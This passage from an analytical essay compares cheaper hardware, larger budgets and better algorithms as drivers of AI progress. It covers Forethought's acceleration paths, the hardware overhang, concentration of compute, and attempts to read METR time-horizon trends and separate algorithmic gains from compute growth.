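| Algorithms, r = 0.7 | 2.8× | 10× | 22× | 78× |
| Algorithms, r = 1 | 3× | 27× | 243× | 59,000× |
| Algorithms, r = 1.26 | 3.2× | 130× | No finite answer | No finite answer |

At r = 1.26 the formula reaches infinity after 4.7 years, so limits it leaves out would constrain progress before then. At r = 0.7 progress slows, and in the tenth year algorithms improve only 1.23-fold, less than the chips do.

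Larger budgets and algorithms with r = 1 follow the same curve for five years and end up 190-fold apart. Anyone watching only the curve couldn't tell which of the two was at work until the budgets stopped growing. The three algorithmic cases are also hard to tell apart at first. (The row for budgets counts yearly spending. A developer that kept its old chips running would do somewhat better after year five.)

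In practice the routes overlap, and Forethought sketches three paths that its feedback loops could produce together:

- On the gradual path, AI research on software and chips isn't enough for progress to accelerate. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots have been building chip factories for some time.
- On the bumpy path, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down. Chips take over, slowly at first.
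- On the rapid path, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so there is no noticeable lull.

Forethought thinks people have given too little thought to the first two paths, where AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. The bumpy path could be especially misleading because many people would take the lull as proof that the acceleration was over.

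Forethought also estimates a theoretical maximum pace, at which effective compute doubles about once a day, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years. Its argument is that developers can already test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and that the number of fruit flies, and so of fruit fly brains, can double within days. This is an argument about what might be possible, and Forethought gives several reasons why the real maximum could be lower.

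### Lead times, secrecy and interruptions

The routes also differ in how quickly they take effect and how much outsiders can see:

| | Cheaper hardware | Larger budgets | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Many months for a new chip, years for a new factory | Weeks to rent chips, a year or two to build a site | Days for fine-tuning, about three months for a new model |
| What outsiders can see | Specifications and prices | Building sites, contracts and company filings | Finished models, but often not the methods |
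| Copying | Easy to buy the chips, very hard to make them | Takes money and a supply of chips | Cheap once the method is known |
| If the route stalls | Developers can still buy more chips of the same quality | Compute grows more slowly, including compute for experiments | Known methods keep working while chips accumulate |

Algorithmic progress is hard to follow even with unusual access. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, it couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. A government that wanted early warning of an acceleration would therefore learn more about spending on compute from construction permits than it could learn about algorithms from any public source.

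During a pause in algorithmic research, the other two routes keep adding to the value of the next discovery. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If it kept growing at that rate through a two-year pause, the first new algorithm afterwards would have 6.8 times as much compute to run on. The gain would be smaller if the pause also reduced revenue. For example, if spending on chips stayed flat while price-performance kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the stock would grow about threefold over the two years.

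### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that could do much more with better algorithms than it does with current ones. When a better algorithm arrives, developers can immediately run it on many existing chips.

If a discovery had let one H100 do the work of a good AI researcher, OpenAI could have run 100,000 of these researchers at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The same discovery would have had 17 times the effect at the later date. The budget route can therefore matter long after spending levels off, because the chips already bought determine how large the next algorithmic jump will be.

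The overhang is worth taking seriously partly because OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a sufficiently valuable algorithm could draw chips away from other uses within weeks. The transformer is a partial precedent because, by the extrapolation described earlier, about three quarters of its 2023 advantage, on a logarithmic scale, was already available at 2017 scale.

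One objection to the idea of an overhang is that hardly any chips are idle. In 2026 developers paid steep prices for every chip they could get, so running a new algorithm would mean displacing work that customers were paying for. This makes an overhang expensive to use, but it wouldn't stop a developer whose new AI earned far more than the old one.

A better objection is that developers use up the overhang as it forms, because they constantly test new methods on larger and larger runs. Reinforcement learning is a useful case because developers already had plenty of chips to run it on. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) noted that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

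The gain from an overhang also happens only once. After developers have switched their existing chips to the new algorithm, compute grows at the normal rate again.

The second objection seems right for ordinary improvements, and the overhang does little to make them more sudden. The overhang matters much more for an AI that can replace human researchers, because the number of copies a developer can run on the first day then determines how fast research goes next.

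### Who gains from each route

Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach a given level of AI ability, but slowly. If hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $5 million in ten years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year and the methods become public, the cost would fall to $5 million in just over two years.

Keeping an algorithm secret matters most at the frontier. A secret algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient lets a small developer match a rival with ten times as many chips. Once it leaks, the rival gets the same gain and is ten times ahead again, or further if the algorithm works best at large scale. Leaks let more people reach today's AI abilities, but they don't close the gap in effective compute between large and small developers.

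Large budgets directly concentrate compute in a few companies. In August 2026, Dylan Patel forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable compute by 2028. He estimated that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for them. He expects them to outbid other buyers because they earn more from each chip. Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, while compute cost $10–15 million per megawatt.

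The forecast requires the two companies' share of new chips to rise quickly. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and they keep taking a third of new compute, they will have about 32% of the total at the end of 2028. To reach half, they would need about 54% of all the compute added in 2027 and 2028. This is possible if their revenue keeps growing much faster than the supply of chips, but a slowdown in sales or a successful competitor would be enough to prevent it. Dylan Patel thinks economies of scale in training and the scarcity of compute also tend to raise their share, and he and his host couldn't settle whether anything would counter these effects.

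Forethought argues that the distribution of power depends on which feedback loops drive progress:

| Loops at work | Who controls progress | Countries most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
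| Software, chip technology and chip production | Also owners of mines, energy and construction | Many, including China and the Gulf states |

If software improvements alone produced a large enough intelligence explosion, power could end up in one country or even one company. Slower paths that need factories would involve many more companies and governments, because any of them could withhold something essential. This argument is strong for physical supplies but weaker for software, because a leaked algorithm could help any government or company that already had a large stock of chips.

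### Does the record match any of these curves?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of the pace of progress. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against human completion time and takes the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three trends:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
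| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Some of the apparent acceleration in these figures comes from the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave longer doubling times, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper.

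The time-horizon scale may also distort the apparent shape of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In METR's data, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed this easier range just when the trend seemed to speed up.

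That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast beyond 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet 3.7, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 113 days between the two releases.

The shape of the curve is also weak evidence about self-acceleration. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, the curve that self-accelerating progress would follow. But AI agents did little research before then, so this test came too early to detect their effect. An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its first half, so the data also might not show that a spending boom is close to its end.

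A change in pace is clearer in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This looks more like a straight line followed by a steeper one than a curve that keeps bending upward. A new method or a new use for compute might produce that pattern.

The shape of progress also depends on how capability is measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. Nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as large an improvement as going from one-week to two-week tasks. Progress can therefore accelerate on one measure and look steady on another, and both measures can be correct.

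### How much of the growth came from algorithms

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* offers a way to separate compute from algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in a family use essentially the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect training compute. Time horizons rose in proportion to compute^0.454, which means that ten times the compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long. The paper then treats algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute:

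growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Since the growth of horizons and compute is known, the equation can be solved for algorithms. The answer is about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.27 on a logarithmic scale.

Tadepalli estimates that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 on a natural-log scale, and algorithmic progress is 1.27 on the same scale, so the algorithmic share is 1.27 ÷ (1.27 + 1.50). The range is 31% to 71%, and two checks based on other data give 40% and 52%.

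The split depends on the period, though. Suppose compute still grows 4.5-fold a year and the exponent stays at 0.454, but the horizon doubles every 131 days. Algorithms would then have to improve almost 16-fold a year, and their share would be 65%. New training methods may instead have let models get more from each unit of compute, in which case the exponent has changed and the calculation fails. The exponent comes from only two families of open models, whose horizons the researchers mostly inferred from other benchmarks, and the relationship levels off somewhat for the largest models.

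A more basic problem is that algorithms' share of growth doesn't show how much growth they would produce without more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons, including the part that comes from algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model reduces the cut only slightly, to about 45%. The model therefore attributes nearly half of the growth to algorithms but implies that almost none of that growth would continue if compute stopped growing. Tadepalli uses the 46% to estimate what software could do with compute held fixed, which requires the opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute.

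The difference greatly affects forecasts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and found that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delays would be longer if the returns to compute diminish, and the levelling off among the largest models is weak evidence that they do.

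Historical data can't show which assumption is right because chips and algorithms improved while budgets grew throughout the period. The faster pace since 2024 also has several possible causes. Reasoning models were an algorithmic advance, but they also took a lot of compute to train and run. Chip sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, just before the acceleration, and the new H100s handled shorter number formats. For a clearer test, one route would have to change while the others stayed on trend. The end of rapid budget growth might provide such a test, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate afterwards.

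### The latest readings

Recent time horizons are much less precise than older ones. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers about 16 months of progress at the trend since 2023. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which shortened recent horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as AI models solved most of the tasks. The trend barely changed, and a chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of 129 days since 2023.

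In November, METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks with an updated set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in mid-2027, about two years earlier than in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's simple extrapolation.

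Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a 40-hour week took about 9.4 doublings over 42 months, or about four and a half months per doubling. A current doubling time of 3.6 months would therefore be a modest acceleration. It could be due to AI assistance with research, but also to the new tasks or the continued growth of compute.

Models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since checkable tasks are the easiest to train on, time horizons measured on them may reflect progress in the part of AI research that was always going to speed up first.

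Data from inside the companies suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress, so this alone would not delay a forecast by much. More importantly, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. Four months is a short time, and staff may have given better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. But if the slower growth continues, benchmark trends will exaggerate how quickly AI is taking over research.
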